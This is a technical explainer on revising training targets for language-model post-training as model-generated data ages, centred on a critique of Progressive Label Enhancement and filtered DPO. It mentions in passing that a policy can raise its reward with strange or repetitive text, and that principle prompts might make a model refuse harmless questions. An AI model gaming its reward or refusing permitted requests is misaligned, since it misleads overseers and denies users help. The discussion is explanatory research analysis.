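# Revising Training Targets as the Quality of Model-Generated Data Changes

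## Training targets and why they can go out of date

A large language model gets its general abilities from predicting text. Developers then train it further, in a phase called post-training, to follow instructions and give answers that people find helpful and safe. Every post-training example has a training target, which specifies what the model should do with a given prompt: imitate a particular response, prefer one response to another, or produce an answer that earns a reward.

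Open projects rely heavily on other language models to write this material. Tülu 3, a family of openly documented models, is typical. Its preference data started from 271,000 prompts. Models such as Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote the responses, and GPT-4o graded them. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost at about $10,000.

A static dataset, collected once and not updated, holds responses of a fixed quality. As the model improves during training, a response that was much better than its own output at the start may end up worse, and training on it then pushes the model toward worse responses. How much harm this does depends on how the training method uses the target.

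### How each method uses its target

Researchers call the model being trained a policy and write it $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. The policy gives every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. Training changes $\theta$ to lower a number called the loss.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has the plainest target, a response to reproduce:

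$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

$D$ is the dataset of prompts and responses, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. A response has a loss of 4.6 if its probability under the policy is 0.01, and 2.3 if its probability is 0.1. Whole paragraphs have far smaller probabilities, but the arithmetic is the same. The formula does not include the quality of $y$, so training raises the probability of poor responses just as it does for good ones.

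Judgements about which of two responses is better are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Hence the preference pair: two responses to one prompt, one marked chosen ($y_c$) and the other rejected ($y_r$). A reward model turns such pairs into scores. It is a network that gives any response a number $r(x,y)$, and its makers fit it so that the difference between two scores predicts the human choice:

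$$p(y_c \text{ beats } y_r) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, if one response scores one point higher than another, people prefer it about 73% of the time. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy then generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps the policy close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the SFT model, because the reward model's scores are reliable only for text similar to its training data.

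Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets to the same goal without the separate reward model. The penalised objective has an exact solution, in which the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Rafailov and colleagues solved that equation for the reward and got

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities sum to one. It is expensive to estimate. But the Bradley–Terry rule uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels, and what remains is a loss in terms of the policy alone:

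$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_c) - \hat r(x,y_r)\big)\big], \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

$D$ is now a dataset of preference pairs. The implicit reward $\hat r$ compares the policy's probability for a response with the reference model's. The loss falls as the chosen response's implicit reward rises relative to the rejected one's. The target is only the ordering of the two responses, and both may be bad.

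Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the sampling of RLHF but replaces the reward model with an automatic check. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the method under that name. The policy writes its own solutions to a problem, for example in mathematics, and a program compares each final answer with a stored one. *DéjàQ* (2026), a paper on generating training problems, writes the reward as 1 or 0, minus the same kind of penalty for drifting from the reference. The target is the answer, and the policy may use any method to reach it. For tasks without a checkable answer, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a recent, looser substitute in which a language model judges the criteria of a rubric one by one.

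### One prompt, three stages

Suppose a prompt asks a model to explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue. The dataset has a chosen response that a careful judge would score 6 out of 10 and a rejected response that the judge would score 4. The policy's own explanations would score about 3 early in training, 6 later on, and eventually 8.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) always trains the policy to make the stored response more probable, however good the policy has become. Suppose the stored response has a quality score of 6. Early on, when the policy's own responses score lower, training on it improves the policy. When the policy already writes responses that score 6, the update changes their wording but not their quality. Once the policy writes responses that score 8, the update does harm. Probabilities sum to one, so making the stored response more probable makes other responses less probable,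 including better ones.

DPO does something less obvious. Rafailov and colleagues show that each update raises the chosen response and lowers the rejected one, with a weight of

$$w = \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_r) - \hat r(x,y_c)\big)$$

Before the first update, the policy equals the reference, so both implicit rewards are zero and $w$ is one half. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the chosen response has since gained 20 units of log-probability relative to the rejected one, $w$ drops to about 0.12. DPO therefore reduces the weight only of pairs that the policy has already learned to separate, regardless of how good the policy's current writing is. A pair that training has barely affected still has a weight near one half at the third stage, when the policy writes responses of quality 8 and the update promotes one of quality 6.

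Although the 6 is worse than what the policy writes, the step from 4 to 6 may still point in a useful direction, such as towards fewer errors. Geng and colleagues tested this with a deliberately silly measure of quality, the number of bold section headings in a response. Their model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, produced 5.9 on average before training. SFT on responses with nine headings raised the average to 24.6, and SFT on responses with three lowered it to 4.4. DPO on pairs that favoured three headings over two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word becoming a heading, and reversing the pairs cut it to 1.1. The experiment varies the data and holds the starting model fixed, whereas in training the model changes and the data stays fixed, but the question in both cases is how the data compares with the model. The experiment also shows that DPO can increase whatever separates the pair far beyond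 what a user would want.

The effects on ordinary benchmarks are smaller but go in the same direction. For the second stage, Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own answers to 50,000 prompts. SFT lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 62.7, while DPO, with those same answers as the chosen responses and a 3B model's answers as the rejected ones, raised it to 64.3. For the third stage, they kept only preference data from models weaker than the one being trained. SFT on this data lowered the 8B model's average to 56.1, while DPO raised it to 64.5. The DPO gains of about half a point are small, but imitating weaker models' text with SFT caused a substantial loss of nearly eight points.

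Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, are more pessimistic about the third stage. They argue that wrongly marking a good response as rejected does little damage, because the policy has many other good responses, whereas marking a poor response as chosen takes probability away from all of them. The two positions are closer than they seem. In Geng and colleagues' larger experiments, the quality gap within a pair predicted most of the benefit, up to a gap of roughly 0.55 on a five-point scale. But chosen responses from a 1.5B Qwen model, which were much weaker than the model being trained, gave less benefit than the gap predicted. So a preference pair, unlike an SFT example, can still be useful after the policy overtakes it, but it becomes less useful the further its chosen response falls behind.

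Training on pairs of high-quality responses can also make a model worse. Geng and colleagues used DPO to train an 8B model on pairs of responses, one from a 72B model and the other from a 32B or 14B model. The 8B model got worse, even though the larger models were all far better than it. The probability of both the chosen and rejected responses fell during training, and Geng and colleagues suspect that the model was unlearning good behaviour along with the rejected text. A rule for revising targets based only on whether the chosen response is better than the model's own would keep these pairs.

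The third stage is not rare. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments with summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summary to the human-written reference about 61% of the time. On a dialogue dataset, GPT-4 also preferred DPO's responses to the chosen ones more often than not. The models had at most 6B parameters, and the comparison used held-out prompts. Still, a policy that beats the chosen responses on new prompts can probably also beat many of the chosen responses in its training set.

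In RLVR, the policy writes new solutions throughout training, so there are no stored solutions to go out of date, but the problems can stop being useful. Many RLVR systems use GRPO, an algorithm that compares several sampled solutions to the same problem. When all of them pass the check, the comparison gives no training signal. A wrong stored answer is worse, because the more often the policy solves that problem correctly, the more often it loses the reward.

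### What training can revise

Revising a target means changing an existing example during training, which a method can do in four ways. It can replace the response, for instance with a better one from the current policy. It can swap the chosen and rejected labels in a preference pair or, in RLVR, correct the stored answer. It can change how much the example affects training, either by multiplying its loss by a weight or, in DPO, by subtracting a margin inside $\sigma$, so that the chosen response needs a larger lead over the rejected one to reach the same loss. It can also drop the example or postpone its use. Morimura and colleagues mention DPO variants of the last two kinds, one with an offset that depends on the quality difference and one that presents the pairs as a curriculum.

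All of these need an estimate of data quality, which can be a reward score, a language model's judgment, agreement among several samples, the policy's confidence, or an automatic check. An inaccurate estimate can turn a good target into a bad one.

With refreshed data, the current policy or a recent copy writes new responses, and a person or a model labels them. Data is on-policy if it comes from the policy being trained, and off-policy otherwise. One cycle of generating, labelling and training is called a round. DPO, as Rafailov and colleagues describe it, begins with samples from the reference model, which is also the starting policy, so the data is on-policy for the first update and gradually becomes off-policy afterwards. In practice, people reuse public datasets, which are off-policy from the start. In the same paper, the summary preferences came from a different, similarly trained model,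 and the dialogue pairs came from an unidentified model.

Filtered DPO, the method of Morimura and colleagues, is a borderline case because it uses the policy's new responses to filter the data but does not train on them. Before each pass through the data, the policy writes one response to every prompt, and a reward model scores it against the chosen response. If the new response scores higher, the method drops the pair. Online DPO would instead train on the new response. Morimura and colleagues argue that filtering therefore depends less on an accurate reward model, which sounds right, since a scoring error can remove a stored pair but cannot introduce a bad response. Other methods replace the old response with the policy's new one, which may improve the target and also brings the data closer to what the policy now writes. When such a method beats training on a static dataset, either change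 could explain the gain, and only a comparison that holds one of them fixed can separate the two.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea of using a model's own predictions as training targets is older than language-model alignment. *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping* (Reed, Lee and colleagues, 2014) traces it to David Yarowsky's 1995 method for distinguishing the senses of a word. In this method, known as self-training, a classifier learned from a few labelled sentences, labelled more sentences itself, and learned again from the larger set. Later work applied self-training to unlabelled images under the name "pseudo-labels".

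Reed and colleagues turned it on labels that exist but may be wrong, the usual meaning of a noisy label. Their target for each class $k$ is a mixture,

$$\lambda\, t_k + (1-\lambda)\, q_k$$

where $t_k$ is the given label (1 or 0), $q_k$ is the model's current probability for that class, and $\lambda$ sets the trust in the label. If a photograph carries the label "cat", the model gives "dog" 0.9 and "cat" 0.1, and $\lambda$ is 0.8, the target becomes 0.82 cat and 0.18 dog. Their reasoning was that a learner's predictions deserve more trust as it improves, though they warned that too much scepticism about labels could produce a "delusional agent". The formula does not quite follow the reasoning, because $\lambda$ stays the same throughout. *L2B* (2022) criticises it for exactly this: one hand-picked value for every example still lets the model fit wrong labels, and it can produce poor corrections.

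One way to update training targets is to correct labels using a confidence threshold that is gradually lowered. *Learning with Feature-Dependent Label Noise* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) first trains a classifier on the noisy labels for a short warm-up. It then flips a label only where the classifier disagrees with it and is very confident, retrains, and repeats until no more labels change, after which it lowers the threshold slightly. Starting with the most confident predictions makes sense if mistakes cluster among ambiguous cases, such as a cat that looks like a dog, because confident predictions are then the most likely to be right.

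In partial-label learning, each example comes with several candidate labels, exactly one of them true. Lv, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Progressive Identification of True Labels for Partial-Label Learning*, start with equal weights, so three candidates get a third each. After that, each candidate's weight is its share of the probability that the model gives to the candidates. Predictions of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 become weights of 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. With the simpler method of picking the most likely label at once, training would keep fitting a wrong first pick to the end. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Progressive Purification for Instance-Dependent Partial Label Learning*, combine this reweighting with a threshold that falls during training, and remove candidates that trail the leading one by more than the threshold. *Investigating ECG Diagnosis with Ambiguous Labels using Partial Label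 Learning* (2025) adapts the reweighting to heart recordings with more than one plausible diagnosis.

*Label Distribution Learning* (2014) gives each example a set of graded weights instead of a single class or a list of classes. A landscape photograph in *From Distance to Direction* (2025) is labeled 0.32 sky, 0.21 mountain, 0.28 lake, 0.13 grass and 0.06 house, where ordinary labels would mark all five as present. Such weights take a lot of work to collect because many annotators have to estimate them by hand. "Label enhancement" methods attempt to recover them from ordinary labels, turning a row of ones and zeros into a row of weights that sum to one. An early method, GLLE, assumes that examples with similar features have similar weights. *Label Distribution Learning from Logical Label* (2023) argues that some of these methods may give positive weight to labels that annotators had marked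 absent.

Progressive Label Enhancement, which shares several researchers with the 2023 purification method, later applied the falling threshold to language models. In image classification, label correction has a fixed target, because the correct label for a photograph of a cat stays the same however good the classifier becomes. But there is no single correct explanation of why the sky is blue, and the best available target improves as the policy does.

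## A threshold that falls during training: Progressive Label Enhancement

Progressive Label Enhancement (PLE) builds its training targets from the policy's own answers. The policy answers each prompt twice, once as usual and once with a short list of rules before the prompt, and a reward model scores both answers. Training then favours the higher-scoring answer by an amount that depends on the gap between the scores and on a threshold that falls during training. Liu, Xu and Geng (2025) presented the method at ICML in *Progressively Label Enhancement for Large Language Model Alignment*. The formulas and results below follow their October 2024 preprint.

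Liu and colleagues wanted to avoid wasting model-generated data. RLHF is often unstable and hard to scale because several models have to interact during training. Simpler methods fine-tune on good responses, but fields such as medicine and chip design rarely have enough of them. RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) generates more: the policy writes several responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and SFT uses the high-scoring ones. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, RAFT drew four responses per prompt, so if it kept only the best one, three quarters of the responses went unused. They wanted to train on all the responses, including the lower-scoring ones, and to let generation and training influence each other. They say they were the first to notice that earlier methods neglected this interaction, which is hard to reconcile with their own description of RLHF, in which the policy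 keeps generating responses and learning from their scores.

### Two answers from one model

PLE begins with ordinary SFT. After that, each training step takes a small batch of prompts and goes through four operations:

1. The policy writes a plain response $y$ to the prompt $x$.
2. The policy writes a principled response $y^{p}$ to the same prompt, this time with three rules in front of it. The rules tell it to steer users away from illegal, immoral or harmful topics, to give accurate, relevant and up-to-date information, and to be positive, interesting, helpful and engaging.
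3. A reward model scores both responses as answers to $x$. The plain response gets $s$ and the principled one gets $s^{p}$.
4. The pair joins a growing training set, and the policy trains on every pair in that set.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the procedure with two prompts. When asked about embezzlement, the model gives unethical help in its plain response but declines in its principled one. When asked what to wear to a job interview, it gives much the same advice in both responses. The model therefore has much more to learn from the embezzlement pair than from the interview pair.

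The same model, with the same parameters, writes both responses, so apart from random variation in sampling, only the rules can make one better than the other. Training then leaves out the rules and changes the probability of the principled response given the prompt alone, $\pi_\theta(y^{p} \mid x)$, so the policy learns to follow the rules without being shown them. This doesn't require a stronger model to supply good answers, but the policy can only learn to write what it can already write when given the rules.

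The design also deals with one form of the ageing problem. If the rules add about one point of quality on the earlier prompt about why the sky is blue, a policy that writes at level 3 gets a target at level 4, and one that writes at level 7 gets a target at level 8. A new target therefore starts slightly ahead of the policy, as long as the rules help and the reward model can recognise the improvement.

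### Two losses with the same form

What happens to a pair depends on its score gap, $g = s^{p} - s$. If the gap exceeds the threshold $\tau$, Liu and colleagues apply a ranking loss, which raises the probability of the principled response and lowers that of the plain one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = -\sum_{g > \tau} \big[\pi_\theta(y^{p} \mid x) - \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

If the gap is at or below the threshold, they regard the two responses as similar in quality and use both, each with its own weight:

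$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{weighted}} = -\sum_{g \le \tau} \big[w\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x) + w^{p}\,\pi_\theta(y^{p} \mid x)\big]$$

$$w = \frac{2e^{s}}{e^{s}+e^{s^{p}}} - 1, \qquad w^{p} = \frac{2e^{s^{p}}}{e^{s}+e^{s^{p}}} - 1$$

The total loss is the sum of the two. The initial threshold is 0.2.

Liu and colleagues call the second loss a weighted form of SFT, which suggests that the policy imitates both responses, the better one more strongly. A little algebra gives a different picture. Adding the weights gives

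$$w + w^{p} = \frac{2(e^{s}+e^{s^{p}})}{e^{s}+e^{s^{p}}} - 2 = 0$$

so whenever one weight is positive, the other is negative by the same amount. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction in $w^{p}$ by $e^{s^{p}}$ gives the size:

$$w^{p} = \frac{2}{1+e^{-g}} - 1 = \frac{1-e^{-g}}{1+e^{-g}} = \tanh\!\left(\frac{g}{2}\right), \qquad w = -\tanh\!\left(\frac{g}{2}\right)$$

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and for small gaps it is close to $g/2$. Both losses therefore have the same form, and PLE amounts to a single ranking loss with a variable weight:

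$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum c(g)\,\big[\pi_\theta(y^{p} \mid x) - \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big], \qquad c(g) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g > \tau \\ \tanh(g/2) & \text{if } g \le \tau \end{cases}$$

Below the threshold, training still pushes the lower-scoring response down, but more gently. If the two scores are equal, both weights are zero and the pair has no effect, whether the responses are both excellent or both terrible. This fits poorly with the aim of using every generated response. A response's influence depends only on the difference between the two scores, not on its own score as Liu and colleagues' description implies.

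The method is named after label enhancement, in which the graded weights are never negative and sum to one. The fractions in the formula also meet these conditions. Used unchanged, they would give a pair with a gap of 0.19 weights of about 0.55 and 0.45, and the policy would imitate both responses. Liu and colleagues instead double each fraction and subtract one, which contrasts the responses by making one weight positive and the other negative. Xu and Geng's later paper with Zhang, Qiao and colleagues, *Beyond “I cannot fulfill this request”* (2026), is closer to the original sense of label enhancement. It converts each binary safety label, safe or harmful, into a continuous distribution of risk to make refusals less rigid.

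The printed losses use the probability of a whole response, whereas the SFT loss uses its logarithm. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a total probability of about $10^{-30}$. Because the gradient of a probability is proportional to the probability itself, such a response would hardly change the model. The code therefore probably uses logarithms or some average over tokens instead. The weights are the same either way.

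### Three pairs

The following table shows the weight on the principled response for three score gaps. The plain response always gets the same weight with the opposite sign.

| Score gap (principled minus plain) | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.18 | Threshold 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.19 | 0.095 | 1 | 1 |
| −2 | −0.76 | −0.76 | −0.76 |

The pair with a gap of 0.5 is above the threshold from the start and gets full weight. The smooth formula would have given it only 0.24.

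A gap of −2 means the rules made the answer much worse, perhaps because they led the model to refuse a harmless question. The weights raise the plain response and lower the principled one, as they should. But PLE applies the threshold to the signed gap, not its size, so it classes this pair as one of "similar quality" even though the scores are far apart. The pair's weight is 0.76 and can never reach 1, while a pair with a gap of 0.21 gets a weight of 1 straight away.

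The oddity is easier to see if we assume that the reward model's scores follow the Bradley–Terry model. People would then choose the higher-scoring response about 88% of the time when the difference is 2 points, and about 55% of the time when it is 0.21. Yet when the scores favour the plain response, PLE gives the larger difference a smaller weight.

At a threshold of 0.2, the pair with a gap of 0.19 has weights of about 0.095 and −0.095. Once the threshold drops to 0.18, the weights become 1 and −1, more than ten times as large, even though the prompt, responses, reward model and scores are all the same. When the threshold $\tau$ falls below a pair's gap, the size of its weights jumps from about $\tau/2$ to 1, so the jump is bigger at lower thresholds. It is a factor of about 10 at a threshold of 0.2 and about 29 at 0.07.

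### Why lower the threshold?

Liu and colleagues say they lower the threshold because plain responses catch up with principled ones as the policy improves. Score gaps then shrink, and most new pairs would fall below the initial threshold. A pair below the threshold with a gap of 0.1 has a weight of only 0.05. Lowering the threshold restores such pairs to full weight and keeps the training signal from fading.

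This makes sense for new pairs, at least if the reward model can be trusted on small differences. But PLE is less like the label-correction methods that inspired it than it looks, because those methods started with confident cases. On the Bradley–Terry reading, PLE's opening threshold of 0.2 already admits pairs in which people would choose the principled response just 55% of the time. A threshold of 0.07 lowers that to about 52%. PLE therefore starts with doubtful cases and moves on to more doubtful ones, unless its reward model uses an unusually narrow scale.

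Another problem is that the algorithm, as Liu and colleagues describe it, never removes a pair from the training set and trains on the entire set at every step. In a run of 100 steps, the policy would train on the first batch 100 times and on the last batch once. Batches from the first half of the run, which the policy wrote when it was weakest, would account for about three quarters of all the updates.

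PLE's data is on-policy when it arrives, then becomes steadily more off-policy. The falling threshold makes this worse for pairs with small gaps. Suppose the policy wrote the 0.19 pair at the first step, when its principled response was worth 4 out of 10 and its plain response slightly less. By the time the policy writes responses worth 6 without any rules, both responses are out of date, yet the lower threshold has raised the pair's weight tenfold. The pair's direction may still be useful, as Geng and colleagues found for DPO with weak responses. But a method meant to track the policy's progress would have more reason to lower the pair's weight than to raise it.

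DPO gives a pair less weight as the policy learns to separate it. PLE's weight depends only on the score gap and the threshold, so a pair the policy has already learned keeps its full weight at every later pass. The PLE loss also has no penalty for moving away from a reference model.

### How dynamic is the threshold?

Liu and colleagues give the update rule for the threshold as

$$\tau_t = \tau_0 \cdot \alpha$$

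where $\tau_0$ is the initial threshold, $t$ is the training step and $\alpha$ is a decay factor of 0.9. Neither quantity on the right changes during training. Taken literally, then, the rule gives $0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.18$ at the first update and 0.18 at every update after that. The printed algorithm has the same formula.

It is probably a slip. The surrounding text describes a threshold that falls progressively, and the convergence theorem in the preprint also relies on one that keeps falling. The intended rule was most likely

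$$\tau_t = \tau_0 \cdot \alpha^{t}$$

which gives 0.18, then 0.162, then 0.146, and about 0.07 after ten steps. After fifty steps the threshold is about 0.001.

Under the literal rule, PLE's threshold is fixed after the first step. Under repeated decay, it falls almost to zero within a few dozen steps if each batch counts as one step, as it does in the algorithm. From then on, nearly every pair with a better principled response gets full weight, however small the difference, while pairs with a better plain response still follow the smooth formula. The published results come from whichever rule the code implements.

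Under either rule, $\tau$ follows a schedule set before training. It would fall just as fast if the policy stopped improving or got worse, or if the gaps between plain and principled responses grew. Liu and colleagues describe PLE as adjusting training "based on the evolving quality of the generated data", and they write in a lay summary for the ICML website that the model chooses the training it needs "based on how well it performs". These descriptions fit the individual pairs, because each new pair is scored and its scores decide how the loss treats it, but they don't fit the threshold, which doesn't depend on those scores.

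The schedule also does not adjust for the reward model's scale. A gap of 0.2 might be tiny for one reward model and large for another, so anyone who switched reward models would have to choose a new threshold by hand.

It would be fairly easy to build a threshold that responds to the data, for example by using the median score gap in the latest batch. If the gaps were 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the threshold would be 0.3. If they later shrank to 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, it would fall to 0.1, and it would rise again if the gaps widened. Since the median scales with the gaps, the same rule would work for reward models with different scales.

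Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for LLM Alignment?*, also take the policy's own progress into account. For each preference pair, they combine an explicit margin, the difference between the reward scores, with an implicit margin, the difference between the policy's current implicit rewards. They argue that relying on only one margin often leads to contradictory evaluations of the same data. In PLE, the 0.19 pair has the same explicit margin throughout training. Its implicit margin would change as the policy learned the pair, so a measure that includes both can distinguish a pair the policy can still learn from from one it has already learned.

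Related evidence comes from partial multi-label learning, where several of an example's candidate labels may be true. *Calibrated Disambiguation for Partial Multi-label Learning* argues that a suitable schedule depends on the dataset, the share of wrong labels and the stage of training. It illustrates this by showing that the best confidence threshold for separating true candidates from false ones changes, and it concludes that the weighting should adapt to feedback from training. Language-model alignment differs in many ways from labelling images, so this does not prove that PLE's schedule is bad, but it makes it unlikely that 0.2 and 0.9 are good values everywhere.

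### The test on Anthropic's HH data

Liu and colleagues tested PLE on Llama 3 8B, an openly available model from Meta. They used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of additional ones. The prompts came from Anthropic's HH dataset of conversations in which people compared two replies for helpfulness or harmlessness. The baselines were SFT, DPO, RAFT and PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm most closely associated with RLHF.

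The main result is the average score that a reward model gave to each trained model's responses. Higher scores are better, but only the differences between them are meaningful, so negative values have no special meaning. The last column uses the Bradley–Terry formula to convert PLE's lead into a preference rate. This rate is only a rough guide to the size of the lead, because it treats the difference in average scores as if it were the difference between the scores of two single responses.

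| Method | Average reward | PLE's lead | Implied preference for PLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLE | −0.75 | | |
| RAFT | −0.82 | 0.07 | 52% |
| PPO | −0.87 | 0.12 | 53% |
| DPO | −0.96 | 0.21 | 55% |
| SFT | −1.34 | 0.59 | 64% |

PLE comes first, well ahead of SFT but only 0.07 ahead of RAFT. If the training reward model used the same scale, PLE would treat two responses that far apart as similar in quality at the start of training. Its lead over PPO would not exceed the initial threshold either, and its lead over DPO would only just exceed it.

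It is difficult to tell whether a lead of 0.07 is more than chance, partly because the preprint gives the number of scored prompts as 1,024 in one place and 2,048 in another. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the two methods' scores vary independently, the standard error of the difference between the two averages would be about 0.044 with 1,024 prompts and 0.031 with 2,048. The lead would then be 1.6 or 2.2 standard errors, on either side of the usual cut-off of about 2. Using the same prompts for both methods would probably reduce the error somewhat. But these estimates leave out the variation between training runs, which can only be measured by training each model more than once with different random seeds, and Liu and colleagues do not report doing so.

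A more serious uncertainty is whether the reward model used in training also scored the final responses. Liu and colleagues don't say, and they never name the reward model. PLE, RAFT and PPO all use a reward model during training, while SFT and DPO do not. If the same model scored the final responses, PLE, RAFT and PPO were judged by the model they had trained with. These three methods took the top three places, which could reflect that advantage or could mean they were simply better. Shared use of the scorer could inflate their lead over DPO and SFT, but it cannot so easily explain PLE's lead over RAFT and PPO, which would have had the same advantage.

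Liu and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is lower when a language model can predict the text more easily. This is useful alongside the reward score because a policy can sometimes raise its reward with strange or repetitive text. PLE's loss does little to prevent that, since it has no penalty for drifting from a reference model. Perplexity can reveal damage to fluency, but it cannot show that an answer is helpful or true.

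Anthropic's language model Claude and five people compared responses to 50 prompts, giving a judgement independent of the reward model. This is the right kind of check, but 50 prompts can only reveal large differences. Under a standard two-sided test with no ties, a method would have to win at least 33 of the 50 comparisons (66%) before chance became an unlikely explanation. If the true preference for PLE over RAFT were near 52%, a test of this size would almost certainly miss it. Having five people judge each pair makes the verdict on that pair more reliable, but it does not increase the number of prompts.

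Liu and colleagues tracked the scores of plain and principled responses during training and found that the gap between them narrowed. This supports their account of how PLE works, since the policy should need the rules less as it learns to write principled responses without them. The gap could also have narrowed because the principled responses got worse, but that is less likely to be the main reason, since the PLE model's final average score is 0.59 above the SFT model's.

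The narrowing gap is also the best argument for lowering the threshold, but it does not show that lowering it helped. That would require a comparison with the threshold fixed at 0.2, and Liu and colleagues did not test different thresholds. Such tests would need only small changes to the code because both losses have the same form. One variant could drop the threshold and use $\tanh(g/2)$ for every pair, and another could give full weight to every pair with a positive gap. PLE's lead over RAFT could be due to the three rules, to pushing down the weaker response, to the repeated passes over old pairs or to the threshold. A version of RAFT that chose among principled as well as plain responses would show how much of the improvement comes from the rules alone.

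All the results come from one 8B model and one dataset, HH, which mixes requests for help with attempts to get harmful answers. PLE's rules address both fairly directly. On mathematics or programming, where a reminder to be ethical and engaging adds little, plain and principled responses might score about the same from the first step. Their weights would then be close to zero below the threshold, and above it the policy would train at full strength on differences that are mostly noise.

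## Benchmark tests of other ways to filter, relabel, reweight and rewrite data

Progressive Label Enhancement (PLE) keeps every pair it generates, so the policy continues to train on responses it wrote when it was much weaker. Other methods remove such examples, swap their labels, change their weights as the policy changes, or rewrite them. Each has beaten training on unrevised data in its developers' own tests. Most also add something else, such as a stronger model or extra noise, so it is hard to tell what caused the improvement.

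### Filtering out pairs that the policy has overtaken

Before each epoch (a full pass through the data), filtered DPO drops every pair whose chosen response gets a lower reward score than the policy's new response to the same prompt. The rejected response doesn't affect this decision, and the method never restores a dropped pair.

Because removal is permanent, one lucky sample can remove a useful pair from the dataset for good. Suppose the chosen response to the prompt about why the sky is blue scores 6, and the policy's responses average 3 before the first epoch, 4.5 before the second and 5.25 before the third, with a standard deviation of 1.5 each time. The chance that a single response scores higher than the stored one is then about 2%, 16% and 31%. By the start of the third epoch's training, there is a 43% chance that the pair has been removed, even though the policy's average score is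 still below 6.

Repeated checks would remove pairs even if the policy never improved. Morimura and colleagues built a mixed dataset from the starting policy's own responses. The chosen response was the best of 16 samples in half of the pairs and the better of two in the other half. With a perfect reward model, identical sampling and an unchanged policy, a best-of-16 pair survives $n$ checks with probability $16/(16+n)$, and a best-of-two pair with probability $2/(2+n)$. After one check, 94% of the better pairs and 67% of the weaker ones remain, so the filter favours good data from the start. But it also keeps discarding good data, and after 16 checks, the maximum in the smaller experiments, only 50% of the better pairs and 11% of the weaker ones remain.

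The experiments used Pythia, a family of small open language models. Morimura and colleagues used a separate "gold" reward model to label the pairs and score the trained policies, which avoided the cost of human judges. On prompts from the AlpacaFarm instruction dataset, a 1.4B policy trained with filtered DPO on the mixed dataset did about as well as one trained with ordinary DPO on best-of-16 pairs alone. With a 160M policy and only better-of-two pairs, filtering improved the result by 4.1%, with a standard error of 1.9%.

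They also tested a 2.8B policy on the HH data, where a quarter of the responses were the original ones and the SFT model wrote the rest. GPT-4o compared each trained policy's responses with the SFT model's:

| Data | DPO's win rate | Filtered DPO's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful, 25% original responses | 54.3% | 62.8% |
| Helpful, 50% original responses | 57.5% | 60.2% |
| Harmless, 25% original responses | 89.1% | 94.4% |
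| Harmless, 50% original responses | 85.6% | 95.5% |

Filtering helped in all four cases. When the dataset held more of the original, better responses, the gain was smaller for helpfulness, as one would expect from a method that removes bad responses, but larger for harmlessness. Two people also compared the outputs for 50 prompts from each dataset and preferred filtered DPO in 66% of their judgements on helpfulness and 60% on harmlessness.

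Morimura and colleagues tested reward models with 14M, 70M and 160M parameters alongside the 160M policy, and the smaller ones worked better. Other studies have found that larger reward models improve results, and Morimura and colleagues do not explain the disagreement.

To avoid dropping good pairs because of a lucky sample, they also tried dropping a pair only if the new response won by some margin. With a larger margin, a larger share of the dropped pairs were poor, but more poor pairs stayed in the dataset and the final policy was generally worse. Keeping a poor pair therefore seems to do more harm than losing a good one. The reward model's mistakes are harder to deal with. If it overrates a poor chosen response, that response tends to pass every check. Such pairs made up a growing share of the remaining data, and the filter caught a smaller fraction of the bad pairs as training went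 on.

ReST (2023) had earlier filtered the policy's own output. *Human-Instruction-Free LLM Self-Alignment with Limited Samples* (Guo, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a repeated process in which the model generates a dataset and a learned reward model removes the poor answers. ReST raises its reward threshold with each filtering step, so the policy trains on fewer, higher-scoring responses. In filtered DPO, the threshold is the score of the policy's latest response to the same prompt, so it rises only if the policy improves.

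### Deciding again which response is better

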